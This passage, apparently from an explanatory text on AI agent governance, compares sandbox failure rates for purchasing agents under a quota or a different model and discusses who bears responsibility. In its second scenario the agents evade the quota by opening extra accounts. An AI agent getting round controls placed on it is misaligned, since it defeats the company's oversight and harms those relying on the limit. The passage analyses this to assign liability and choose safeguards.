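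| Version | Failures in 20 runs, first possibility | Failures in 20 runs, second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 16 |
| Quota | 3 | 14 |
| Other model | 13 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 1 |

In the first case, the company should install the quota. The agents had no authority to impose one on each other, so the company is responsible for its absence. The company doesn't have to copy a human institution. Gurney (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, argues that familiar institutions suit people, whose minds are private and who can't copy skills, and that engineered agents may make other arrangements possible. The company could let each agent inspect the others' plans before ordering, which human buyers might refuse to allow.

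The company also has to check that the quota works outside the sandbox. Suppose a quarter of its offices can't tell which agent placed an order, so the quota has no effect there. If the sandbox rates hold, the average failure rate across all offices is:

0.75 × 15% + 0.25 × 80% = 31%

That is about twice the sandbox rate with the quota, so those offices need a way to identify agents before they can rely on it.

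In the second case, the agents get around the quota by opening extra accounts, and the company should switch to the other model. That model fails in 10% of runs even without a quota, so switching doesn't depend on every office being able to identify its agents. If the original agents still evade the quota when the prompts are neutral and evasion isn't rewarded, the model's developer also has a problem to fix. The company would still be responsible if it used those agents anyway. It saw the quota fail in 14 of 20 sandbox runs, so it could hardly argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.
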